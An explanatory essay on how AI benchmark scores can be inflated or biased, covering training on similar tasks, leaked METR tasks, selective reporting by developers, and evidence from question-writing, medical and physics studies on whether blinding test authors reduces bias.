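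A model can also overfit to a benchmark through training on similar tasks. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reports that newer open models scored higher on MMLU and GSM8K than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. But when the researchers gave every model the same extra training for these kinds of questions, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared, so much of it had apparently come from earlier practice on similar questions. Rebuilding either benchmark with new questions might not have revealed this, because the practice would have helped on those too.

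Some developers have chosen among more versions than the 20 in the example. Cruz and Aji report that developers tested as many as 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, then published only the best result.

A gap between scores on an old test and a new one can have causes other than overfitting. Cruz and Aji describe a corrected edition of GSM8K on which Llama 405B made eight times as many errors as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two had made the same number of errors on the original, where faulty questions hid the difference between them. A researcher comparing GSM8K with a cleaner new test could easily have mistaken Llama's extra errors for overfitting.

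### Benchmarks that developers report and those they don't

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for overfitting across many benchmarks at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on one scale with a formula much like METR's:

predicted score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is a model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The model should score 50% when C equals D. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year.

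The researchers called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight large developers had publicly reported a score on it. They then estimated each model's capability twice, once from reported benchmarks and once from unreported ones. If developers were training for the benchmarks they report, or reporting only the ones where their models did well, the first estimate should be higher.

Unreported benchmarks tend to be newer and harder, so the researchers used only benchmarks created since 2024. This left nine reported benchmarks, which they compared with ten unreported ones. They put one benchmark in both groups as an anchor, because the two capability scales would otherwise have no common point. They repeated the analysis with different anchors and averaged the results.

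Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks. At 0.55 units a year, that is about two and a half months of progress. By the paper's conversion, the same difference would make a time horizon about 56% longer, which would matter to someone comparing individual models.

But the difference could easily be due to chance. For each anchor, the researchers split the other benchmarks into two random groups 100 times and recalculated the difference. Depending on the anchor, 10 to 37% of the random splits (22% on average) produced a difference as large as the real one. The difference is therefore not statistically significant evidence of gaming.

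It could still have missed a moderate effect. If the random differences roughly follow a bell curve, only a gap of about 0.2 units or more, equal to at least four months of progress, would have been significant. Training on similar tasks could also raise both estimates. For example, training for the coding benchmarks that developers report would probably also raise scores on GSO-Bench, one of the unreported benchmarks, which tests how well models speed up software.

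An average over all developers can also hide one developer's behavior. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its general capability predicted. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind concentrate on different skills. Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers in the test, funded the study and employs two of its authors.

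### Public and private tasks in HCAST

METR records how private each HCAST task is. According to the HCAST contributor abstractapplic, there are four levels:

- Only METR has seen and used the task.
- The problem is online, but the solution is not.
- Both are online.
- The solution is online and looks especially easy for a model to memorise.

These labels depend partly on trust. abstractapplic's own task had the most private label, but METR would have had trouble finding out whether the contributor had reused the idea elsewhere or posted a solution.

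Leaks could make METR's trend too steep, because only later models can benefit from them. abstractapplic wrote the task in April 2024, so no model before GPT-4o could have trained on it. abstractapplic tested whether leaks had steepened the trend by recalculating it with only the fully private HCAST tasks.

The first attempt also left out SWAA, and only 32 of the study's 170 tasks remained. METR's Thomas Kwa replied that having so few tasks would make the error bars about 2.3 times as wide, and that losing the models from before GPT-4 would widen them by another factor of about three, making them 6.9 times as wide in all. When Kwa extended the 2024–2025 trend using only these tasks, the 80% confidence interval for when AI could do month-long tasks ran from early 2026 to mid-2047.

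abstractapplic then put SWAA back, since METR had written it in-house and kept it private. The trend now reached month-long tasks in mid-2030, or in mid-2029 using only models since GPT-4o. Those dates are about half a year and two years later than with all the tasks. The delay is what one would expect if leaks had helped the newer models, but such a small set of tasks could produce it by chance.

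Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says that around 34% of HCAST tasks (64) have public solutions, and concludes that these are almost certainly in the training data of leading models. METR gives a lower count for its January 2026 suite. Its analysis of modelling assumptions lists public problems and solutions for 28 of 157 HCAST tasks, 1 of 66 SWAA tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks. The public listings include a request that developers not train on them. Public solutions could leak into training data, but their being public doesn't prove that a particular model learned them.

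Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon falls sharply when the public tasks are excluded, mostly because of RE-Bench, and it is hard to tell whether the model was trained on those tasks or is just better at that kind of work. On four of the five RE-Bench tasks, its predecessor Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0 to 50% of attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100%. Training on leaked solutions could cause such a jump. But Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other problems that, like the RE-Bench tasks, involve optimising something.

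METR's comparison can't settle the question, because removing the public tasks removes every RE-Bench task and so also changes the type of work being tested. New private research problems of the same type would be a better check. If Opus 4.6 did equally well on those, leaked solutions would be unlikely to explain its performance.

### Training towards METR's tasks

A developer could also raise a model's time horizon without seeing any private task. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, points out that the best models' horizons that year fell between one and four hours, where METR had only 14 tasks. The published description of HCAST lists the topics of its tasks, and many in roughly this range are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems. A developer could buy or generate thousands of similar tasks for training.

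The post argues that METR's graph measures exactly the skills developers are working on, so progress on it may not carry over to other work. It doesn't accuse developers of aiming at the graph, since they have commercial reasons to improve these skills anyway.

The post gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example. The model succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but on none lasting two to four hours, which pulled its estimated horizon down to 59 minutes. The longer group had only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests. The post suggests that safety concerns led Anthropic to avoid training the model in hacking. If so, a less cautious company could have achieved a longer horizon with an equally capable model.

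One commenter suggested a shortcut for estimating how much each task matters. If task lengths are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, the 50% horizon is roughly the length at which the number of longer tasks the model passes equals the number of shorter ones it fails. The 14 tasks between one and four hours span two doublings, so there are about seven per doubling. Each extra success then multiplies the horizon by 2^(1/7), an increase of about 10%, and seven extra successes double it.

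METR staff accepted part of the criticism. Kwa replied that the limited number and range of tasks was near the top of his list of reasons people overrate time horizons. In his January note on the metric's limitations, he also acknowledged that developers can turn anything a computer can grade into a training exercise. To write gradable tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance at all, METR would have to make them more realistic than the developers' exercises, which is hard.

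They rejected the post's claim that METR's choice of curve almost guarantees exponential growth. A METR employee fitted a different curve and still found exponential growth. In the note, Kwa defends the long-run growth rate rather than any single model's horizon. This distinction is reasonable because a constant amount of overfitting would lengthen every horizon without changing the doubling time. But if developers train more each year on the kinds of tasks METR uses, the measured growth will be faster than the real growth.

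In January, METR (2026) more than doubled the number of its tasks rated at eight hours or longer. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that require judgment, according to Newsroom America. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The weaker results could mean that developers have trained mainly on work that computers can check, or that judgment is harder for models. Either way, good scores on coding tasks would have been a poor guide to how models did on this work.

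### Private, fresh and sealed tests

Keeping tasks private is the simplest protection against developers training on them. Developers can still train on similar tasks, and METR has to send even its private tasks to the computers that run the model. For open models hosted by other companies, METR requires a provider that supports zero data retention, meaning the provider doesn't store what METR sends, but METR can't easily check this.

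Keeping a test secret helps prevent training and tuning on it, whether or not its authors were blinded. But if they wrote the tasks against one company's model, the test will still be unfair to that model, and secrecy will make the bias harder for outsiders to notice.

Fresh tasks, written after developers have finished training, protect against leaks even if the organisers publish them straight after the test. Blinding matters more for these tasks, especially when the aim is to detect overfitting. Suppose a model scores 70% on an old benchmark, including 10 points from memorised answers. If the author of a new benchmark tries items on the model until it scores 70% again, the new items will be too easy and the comparison will hide the overfitting. If she keeps only items that the model fails, its score will drop even if there was no overfitting. She should instead match the difficulty of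 the old and new items by testing them on people.

Cruz and Aji propose an annual or occasional exam modelled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. It would work as follows:

1. Organisers publish the rules, scoring methods and limits on computing time, but not the types of task.
2. Outside authors submit tasks, and a small committee chooses among them and seals the final set. The organisers publish a digital fingerprint of the encrypted file, so that anyone can later confirm that nobody changed it.
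3. Developers submit a fixed version of each model before they learn anything about the tasks.
4. The organisers run every model with the same software. If they find a scoring bug, they disclose it, fix it and rerun all the models.
5. They publish the tasks, the scoring code and the results.

Task authors are not allowed to enter a model in the same round. Alternatively, the organisers could let them enter if strict firewalls keep the sealed tasks from anyone working on the model.

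Sealing should prevent developers from training on the items or choosing a version by its exam score. Hiding the task types also makes it harder to train on similar tasks, although developers could guess likely types and would learn more after each round. A company that won't hand over its model would let the organisers test it over the internet. Cruz and Aji recommend listing these results separately, because the company could change the model or pass the questions to another system without the organisers knowing.

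Nobody has run such an exam yet. The suggested pilot would have only 5 to 10 tasks, each with 100 to 500 questions. Cruz and Aji acknowledge that with so few tasks, the ranking might depend on which skills the committee chose.

The proposal's firewall stops information about the tasks from reaching the models' developers, but the proposal doesn't require authors to be blind to the models' performance. In their call for tasks, the organisers ask for "difficult tasks for LLMs" and a note on the mistakes that each task should expose. The easiest way for an author to meet that request is to try drafts on a public model and keep the ones it fails. That model, or its successor, would then be at a disadvantage in the exam. The organisers could avoid this by asking for tasks that are difficult for people, forbidding authors to test drafts on any model, and leaving the scoring checks to staff who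 play no part in choosing the tasks.

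## Tests of whether blinding reduces bias

An author who sees which questions a model gets wrong can write more questions like them, but that doesn't tell us how much bias blinding removes in practice. To measure this, researchers could randomly assign some authors to watch a model attempt their drafts and others to write without a model, then compare how models score on the two sets of tasks. We know of no such experiment on a current AI benchmark. The closest is a 2021 study of short reading questions, which used models that are now very old.

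### An experiment with 741 question writers

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, hired 741 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each worker read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions about them and highlighted the answers in the text. The researchers randomly assigned the workers to three groups. One group tried to write questions that the language model BERT-large would answer incorrectly, another did the same for ELECTRA-large, a slightly newer model, and the third wrote questions without a model.

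Writers in all three groups worked from the same 10,000 passages and earned 75 cents for each set of five questions. Those who faced a model also earned 15 cents for every question it got wrong, which could double their pay. Other workers checked about a fifth of the questions, and the researchers discarded all of a writer's questions if at least 20% of those checked were faulty. The project took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions.

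People asked different questions when they were trying to fool a model. In sets of 1,130 questions, 148 began with "when" if the writers had no model, 103 if they were trying to fool BERT, and 50 if the questions did fool it. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was good at finding dates and that writers noticed and moved on to other subjects. In samples of 100 questions, the number needing numerical reasoning rose from 7 to 18. Authors therefore steer towards a model's weaknesses even when they spend only about half a minute on each question.

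The study was mainly about training data. The researchers trained three models on each group's questions and tested them on other datasets. Training on questions written against a model usually improved performance on other questions of that kind but lowered it on other types of questions. For example, BERT did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside datasets when its training questions came from writers who worked without a model, with gains of more than 10 percentage points on six of them.

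This shows which questions models learn most from, but a benchmark maker needs to know which questions test models fairly. A set with few questions about dates may teach a model little about them and still rank models correctly, if all the models are equally good at dates.

### How the models scored on each group's questions

The published results also allow a rough test of benchmark bias, although Kaushik and colleagues didn't set out to run one. Before training any model on the new questions, they scored the models on test samples set aside from each group. RoBERTa-large can serve as a held-out model because no writer in the study saw its answers.

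For each model that writers could see, the researchers compared three equally sized sets of questions: those by writers who saw no model, a random selection of those by writers trying to fool the model, and only those that fooled it. The table shows how often each model's answer exactly matched the official answer.

| Questions | Visible model | RoBERTa (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| **BERT visible** | | |
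| No model in view | 32.5% | 32.7% |
| Written to fool BERT, random selection | 29.6% | 28.6% |
| Written to fool BERT, successes only | 0.0% | 7.3% |
| **ELECTRA visible** | | |
| No model in view | 44.8% | 64.5% |
| Written to fool ELECTRA, random selection | 40.2% | 59.1% |
| Written to fool ELECTRA, successes only | 0.0% | 49.2% |

Writing questions against a visible model made them somewhat harder for both that model and RoBERTa, but the visible model lost less. When the visible model was BERT, it lost 2.9 points between the first set and the second, while RoBERTa lost 4.1. When it was ELECTRA, it lost 4.6 points and RoBERTa lost 5.4. If watching a model had biased the questions against that model in particular, it should have lost more than RoBERTa.

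In this experiment, discarding the questions that the model could answer lowered scores far more than letting writers see the model did. RoBERTa's score fell by 25 points in the first comparison and 15 in the second, and its lead over ELECTRA grew from 20 points to 49.

The way the researchers chose passages makes the small differences in the random sets a little more convincing. They used only passages with at least one question that had fooled the visible model, and took more questions from passages with more such questions. This counts the visible model's chance failures against it in the second set but not in the first, so it should have exaggerated any disadvantage.

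These figures are limited evidence. The standard error of each comparison is at least 2 points, so the comparisons could have missed a bias of about 3 points against the visible model. RoBERTa also has nearly the same design as BERT and may share many of its weaknesses.

The results were different when the researchers retrained the models on a smaller part of the original data. BERT lost 4.3 points between the first two sets, and RoBERTa lost 2.0. In a separate comparison, ELECTRA lost 16.3 points and RoBERTa lost 4.0. ELECTRA's apparently serious disadvantage is hard to trust, because the retrained model did oddly well on the questions by writers with no model. It scored 53.6% on them, while the version trained on more data scored 44.8%.

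The study also can't separate the effect of seeing a model from the effect of being paid to fool it, because the writers who saw the model were also the ones paid. METR's authors would have had no such bonus if METR had let them watch GPT-2. By contrast, a contributor to Humanity's Last Exam could spend days on one question and earn up to $5,000, and so had much more time and reason to find a model's weak points than a writer offered 15 cents.

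### A comparison on a newer benchmark

*AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) reports a more recent comparison, but it uses language models as the benchmark authors, to build tests of whether AI-written code works and is secure. The paper adds a second set of 40 scenarios built with entirely different models, then tests three groups of models on both sets: those that helped build the first, those that helped build the second, and those that helped build neither.

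The third group shows whether one set is simply harder. *AutoBaxBuilder* reports that models had no systematic advantage on the set they helped build, and that the models ranked similarly on both sets, with a correlation above 0.9.

That is reassuring about large biases. But the correlation across a whole list of models can be high even if a bias of a few points favours one of two closely matched models, and 40 scenarios are too few to detect a small bias reliably. Models also helped to build both sets, so the comparison can't show what a blinded human author would have written.

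### METR's trend with and without SWAA

METR's data may offer a limited test of blinding, because SWAA was written without knowledge of model performance, and METR did not promise this for its longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon doubled every 212 days on all their tasks, using models from 2019 to 2025, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. Without SWAA, and using only models from 2023 to 2025, it doubled every 191 days, or about 3.8-fold growth a year.

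The agreement is good evidence that SWAA alone didn't create the exponential trend. It is only weak evidence about the effect of blinding, because the two estimates cover different years as well as different tasks. Progress may have sped up in 2024, which would shorten the second doubling time even if every author had worked blind.

GPT-2 and GPT-3 fail nearly all the longer tasks, and later models pass nearly all of SWAA, the blinded suite. No model therefore gets a precise score on both kinds of task, so comparing the same models on both can't show whether the two would give a model the same horizon.

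The tasks also differ in length and format, so the jump in success rates where the two suites meet cannot be attributed to blinding. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the expected straight-line fall in success with the logarithm of task length seems to hold only for SWAA, and that tasks longer than a minute follow a quite different pattern. If so, extending a line from one suite to the other is not a reliable way to check whether the blinded tasks are unusually easy or hard.

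A fairly small error in SWAA could produce the gap between doubling times of 212 and 191 days. Six years contain about 10.3 doublings at the slower rate and 11.5 at the faster one. If GPT-2's true horizon were 2.2 times shorter than METR estimated, and the latest model's horizon were correct, the long trend's doubling time would fall to about 191 days. Bias in the tasks could cause an error of that size, but so could the small number of tasks or METR's use of a model to write many of them.

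Ordinary changes to a suite can affect the trend at least as much. METR reports that its estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, or by 18%, when it revised its tasks in January 2026. The trends with and without SWAA differ by 10%.

Smaller sets of tasks are even less informative. *Notes on the long tasks METR paper* sometimes found a negative slope for the trend when using only the fully private tasks, without SWAA and RE-Bench.

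METR could learn more by asking two groups to write tasks of the same length and format, one with access to a model and one without. Tasks of 5 to 15 minutes would be a good choice, because METR has few tasks just below that range and many models succeed on some of these but not others.

### Blinded assessors in medicine

Medical researchers have studied blinding for much longer. In many clinical trials, an assessor decides whether each patient has recovered, and may judge more generously if they know the patient got the new treatment. A blinded assessor doesn't know which treatment the patient got.

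In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) found 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome. Most outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed. For each trial, the researchers used each group's assessments to calculate the treatment's odds ratio (the odds of failure with the treatment divided by the odds without it). They then divided the unblinded assessors' odds ratio by the blinded assessors'. A result below 1 means the treatment looked better to assessors who knew which patients had received it.

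The average was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.96. In an invented example, 50 of 100 untreated wounds fail to heal, and a blinded assessor counts 40 failures among 100 treated ones. The odds ratio is (40/60) ÷ (50/50), or 0.67. An unblinded assessor with the average bias would get 0.64 times that, or 0.43, the same as counting 30 failures among the treated wounds.

In the typical trial, changing the verdict on 3% of patients would have removed the difference. Similarly, when reviewers decide whether to excuse a model's failures, a few generous decisions could change which of two models with close scores ranks first.

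A later and much larger study found a different result. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (MetaBLIND), used 142 meta-analyses covering 1,153 trials. A meta-analysis combines the results of trials on the same medical question. Within each one, they compared trials that used blinding with trials that didn't. For subjective outcomes judged by an assessor, the average ratio was 1.01, which means no exaggeration.

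MetaBLIND may have found no effect partly because it compared different trials. Hróbjartsson, in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, prefers comparisons within a trial because the blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients. Trials that use blinding may also be larger and better run, so a difference between trials may be due to good management rather than blinding. But this would usually make blinding look more important than it is, so it doesn't readily explain MetaBLIND's result. Moustgaard and colleagues say that blinding may matter less than people think, or that their study may have been too imprecise or affected by other differences between trials. They recommend that trials keep using blinding.

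Reviews of this research also disagree with each other. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* had already listed an average of 1.01 from comparisons between trials alongside the 0.64 from comparisons within trials. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) gathered 47 studies and found exaggeration with both types of comparison.

| Source | What it compared | Average ratio | 95% interval |
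|---|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues | Two kinds of assessor in the same 21 trials | 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.96 |
| Moustgaard and colleagues | Different trials, from 46 meta-analyses | 1.01 | 0.86 to 1.18 |
| Pitre and colleagues | Two kinds of assessor in the same 83 trials | 0.86 | 0.81 to 0.92 |
| Pitre and colleagues | Different trials, 1,579 in all | 0.82 | 0.71 to 0.96 |
| Pitre and colleagues | Different trials, 397 in all, adjusted for other features | 1.04 | 0.88 to 1.22 |

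These rows aren't independent, since the reviews include some of the same trials. Still, a ratio of 0.90 falls inside all five intervals, so a modest average bias would fit the evidence better than a ratio of 0.64 or no bias. The ratio also varied widely between trials, from 0.02 to 14.4 in the 21 that Hróbjartsson and colleagues studied.

The medical figures apply more directly to people who grade answers while knowing which model wrote them than to benchmark authors. An assessor judges results after the treatment, so a bias towards one treatment directly affects the comparison. A benchmark author builds the test beforehand and can make it harder for every model without changing their order. However, the author can also react to a model's answers repeatedly, which gives a bias more chances to grow. Grading the answers with a program would remove the graders' bias but not the author's.

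The disagreement in medicine is also a reason not to compare blinded benchmarks with unblinded ones. SWAA and Humanity's Last Exam differ in their subjects, authors, pay and checks, so a difference in their results would be very weak evidence about blinding. Researchers need to compare blinded and unblinded authors working on the same project.

### Hiding the result in physics

Physicists sometimes use blind analysis, in which they hide the result from themselves while they decide how to analyse the data. For example, a computer may add a secret number to the quantity they are measuring and remove it only after they have decided which data to exclude and which corrections to make. They can still look for faults in the equipment, but they can't stop looking as soon as the answer matches their expectations.

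One weakness of SWAA is that its authors already knew the trend among newer models. METR could have used this approach to address that by fixing the tasks, their weights and the curve before anyone saw where GPT-2 landed on the graph. A secret number wouldn't blind an author who reads a model's answers, though, since the answers show which questions are hard for the model.

*BioEVAL* plans a similar freeze for its future releases. Several experts will review each question, settle disagreements by rules fixed in advance, and finish the benchmark before any model attempts it. For the current release, the organisers ran models on 380 questions, then withheld 21 because of an expert audit. They expect the new order to reduce bias from individual contributors but haven't tested this.

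### An experiment on benchmark authors

The missing experiment would need two models, A and B, of similar ability but from different model lines. The organisers would randomly assign authors to two groups with the same subjects, pay and time limits. Authors in the open group could run model A on their drafts as often as they liked, while those in the blinded group would see no model attempts. Nobody would run model B until every task was final. The organisers could drop faulty tasks, but only on the advice of human reviewers who didn't know which group had written each task.

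Both models and a new group of people would then attempt all the tasks. Suppose they got these scores:

| | Tasks by blinded authors | Tasks by authors who saw model A |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 45% |
| Model B | 58% | 50% |
| People | 80% | 78% |

Model A leads by 2 points on the first set and trails by 5 on the second, so seeing model A biased the ranking against it by 7 points. Model B's score also fell, by 8 points, although no author had seen model B. People's scores fell by only 2 points. Seeing model A therefore made the tasks harder for models in general and widened the gap between models and people.

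The number of tasks needed depends on how much the difference between the two models' results varies from task to task. If each result is a pass or a fail, the difference is 1 when only A passes, −1 when only B passes and 0 otherwise. Its variance is about 0.3 if the models disagree on 30% of tasks and each wins about half of those. For an 80% chance of detecting a bias of size δ at the usual 5% significance level, each group must write

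n = 2 × 0.3 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

tasks. That is about 1,900 per group for a bias of 5 points and 470 for a bias of 10. Five points is a sensible target, since the own-vote penalties that Li measured with eight-model panels were about that large.

The formula treats every task as independent, but one author's tasks tend to resemble each other. If each author writes m tasks and results on the same author's tasks have a correlation of ρ, the organisers must multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The table uses ρ = 0.05, which is a guess.

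| Bias to detect | Tasks per group if independent | Tasks per group with 20 per author | Authors per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,900 | 3,700 | 184 |
| 10 points | 470 | 920 | 46 |

Asking each author for 5 tasks instead of 20 would reduce the 3,700 tasks to about 2,300, but the organisers would need about 450 authors in each group. Those authors would also have less time to learn model A's weaknesses, which might make the bias smaller. Running each model several times on every task would help a little by averaging out some of the luck.

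An experiment of this size is possible for short questions. Humanity's Last Exam had almost 1,000 contributors and received about 13,000 questions that had passed its model check, so its organisers could have assigned some contributors to write without a model. Long tasks would cost much more. Detecting a 10-point bias would take 940 tasks even if they were all independent, which comes to about $2.8 million at the $3,000 that METR's bounty would have paid for a ten-hour task. An experiment with only 66 tasks in each group, the number in SWAA, would probably miss any bias below about 27 points.

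Organisers who mainly want to know about rankings could use far fewer tasks by showing model A to one group of benchmark authors and model B to the other. If seeing a model lowers its score by 5 points relative to its rival's, the gap between the two models' scores would differ by 10 points between the groups, and 470 independent tasks per group would be enough to detect this. Organisers would still need a blinded group to find out whether seeing any model makes tasks harder for all models.

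Another group could see model A and earn a bonus for each task the model fails. Comparing this group with the one that only sees the model would separate the effect of seeing the model from the effect of the bonus, which Kaushik and colleagues couldn't do.

Keeping the blinded authors blind might be the hardest part, because most of them could try their drafts on a chatbot at home. If a fifth of them secretly used model A as much as the open group did, a 5-point bias would look like 4 points, and each group would need about 2,900 independent tasks instead of 1,900. The organisers could supervise the writing, or at least ask authors afterwards whether they had used a model, in a survey that doesn't affect their pay.

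The experiment should also measure whether blinding leads authors to write more faulty tasks. Reviewers could take a random sample of tasks from both groups, shuffle them together, and check them for wrong answers and unclear instructions. If the blinded authors' tasks were fairer to model A but had twice as many faults, organisers might do better to let a separate engineer run models on finished drafts and report only the faults.

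Blinding could still be useful even if a test found no significant bias. With 1,900 independent tasks per group and a measured bias of zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −3.5 to +3.5 points. That would rule out a bias as large as the one in the example, but not one large enough to reverse the order of two leading models 2 points apart.
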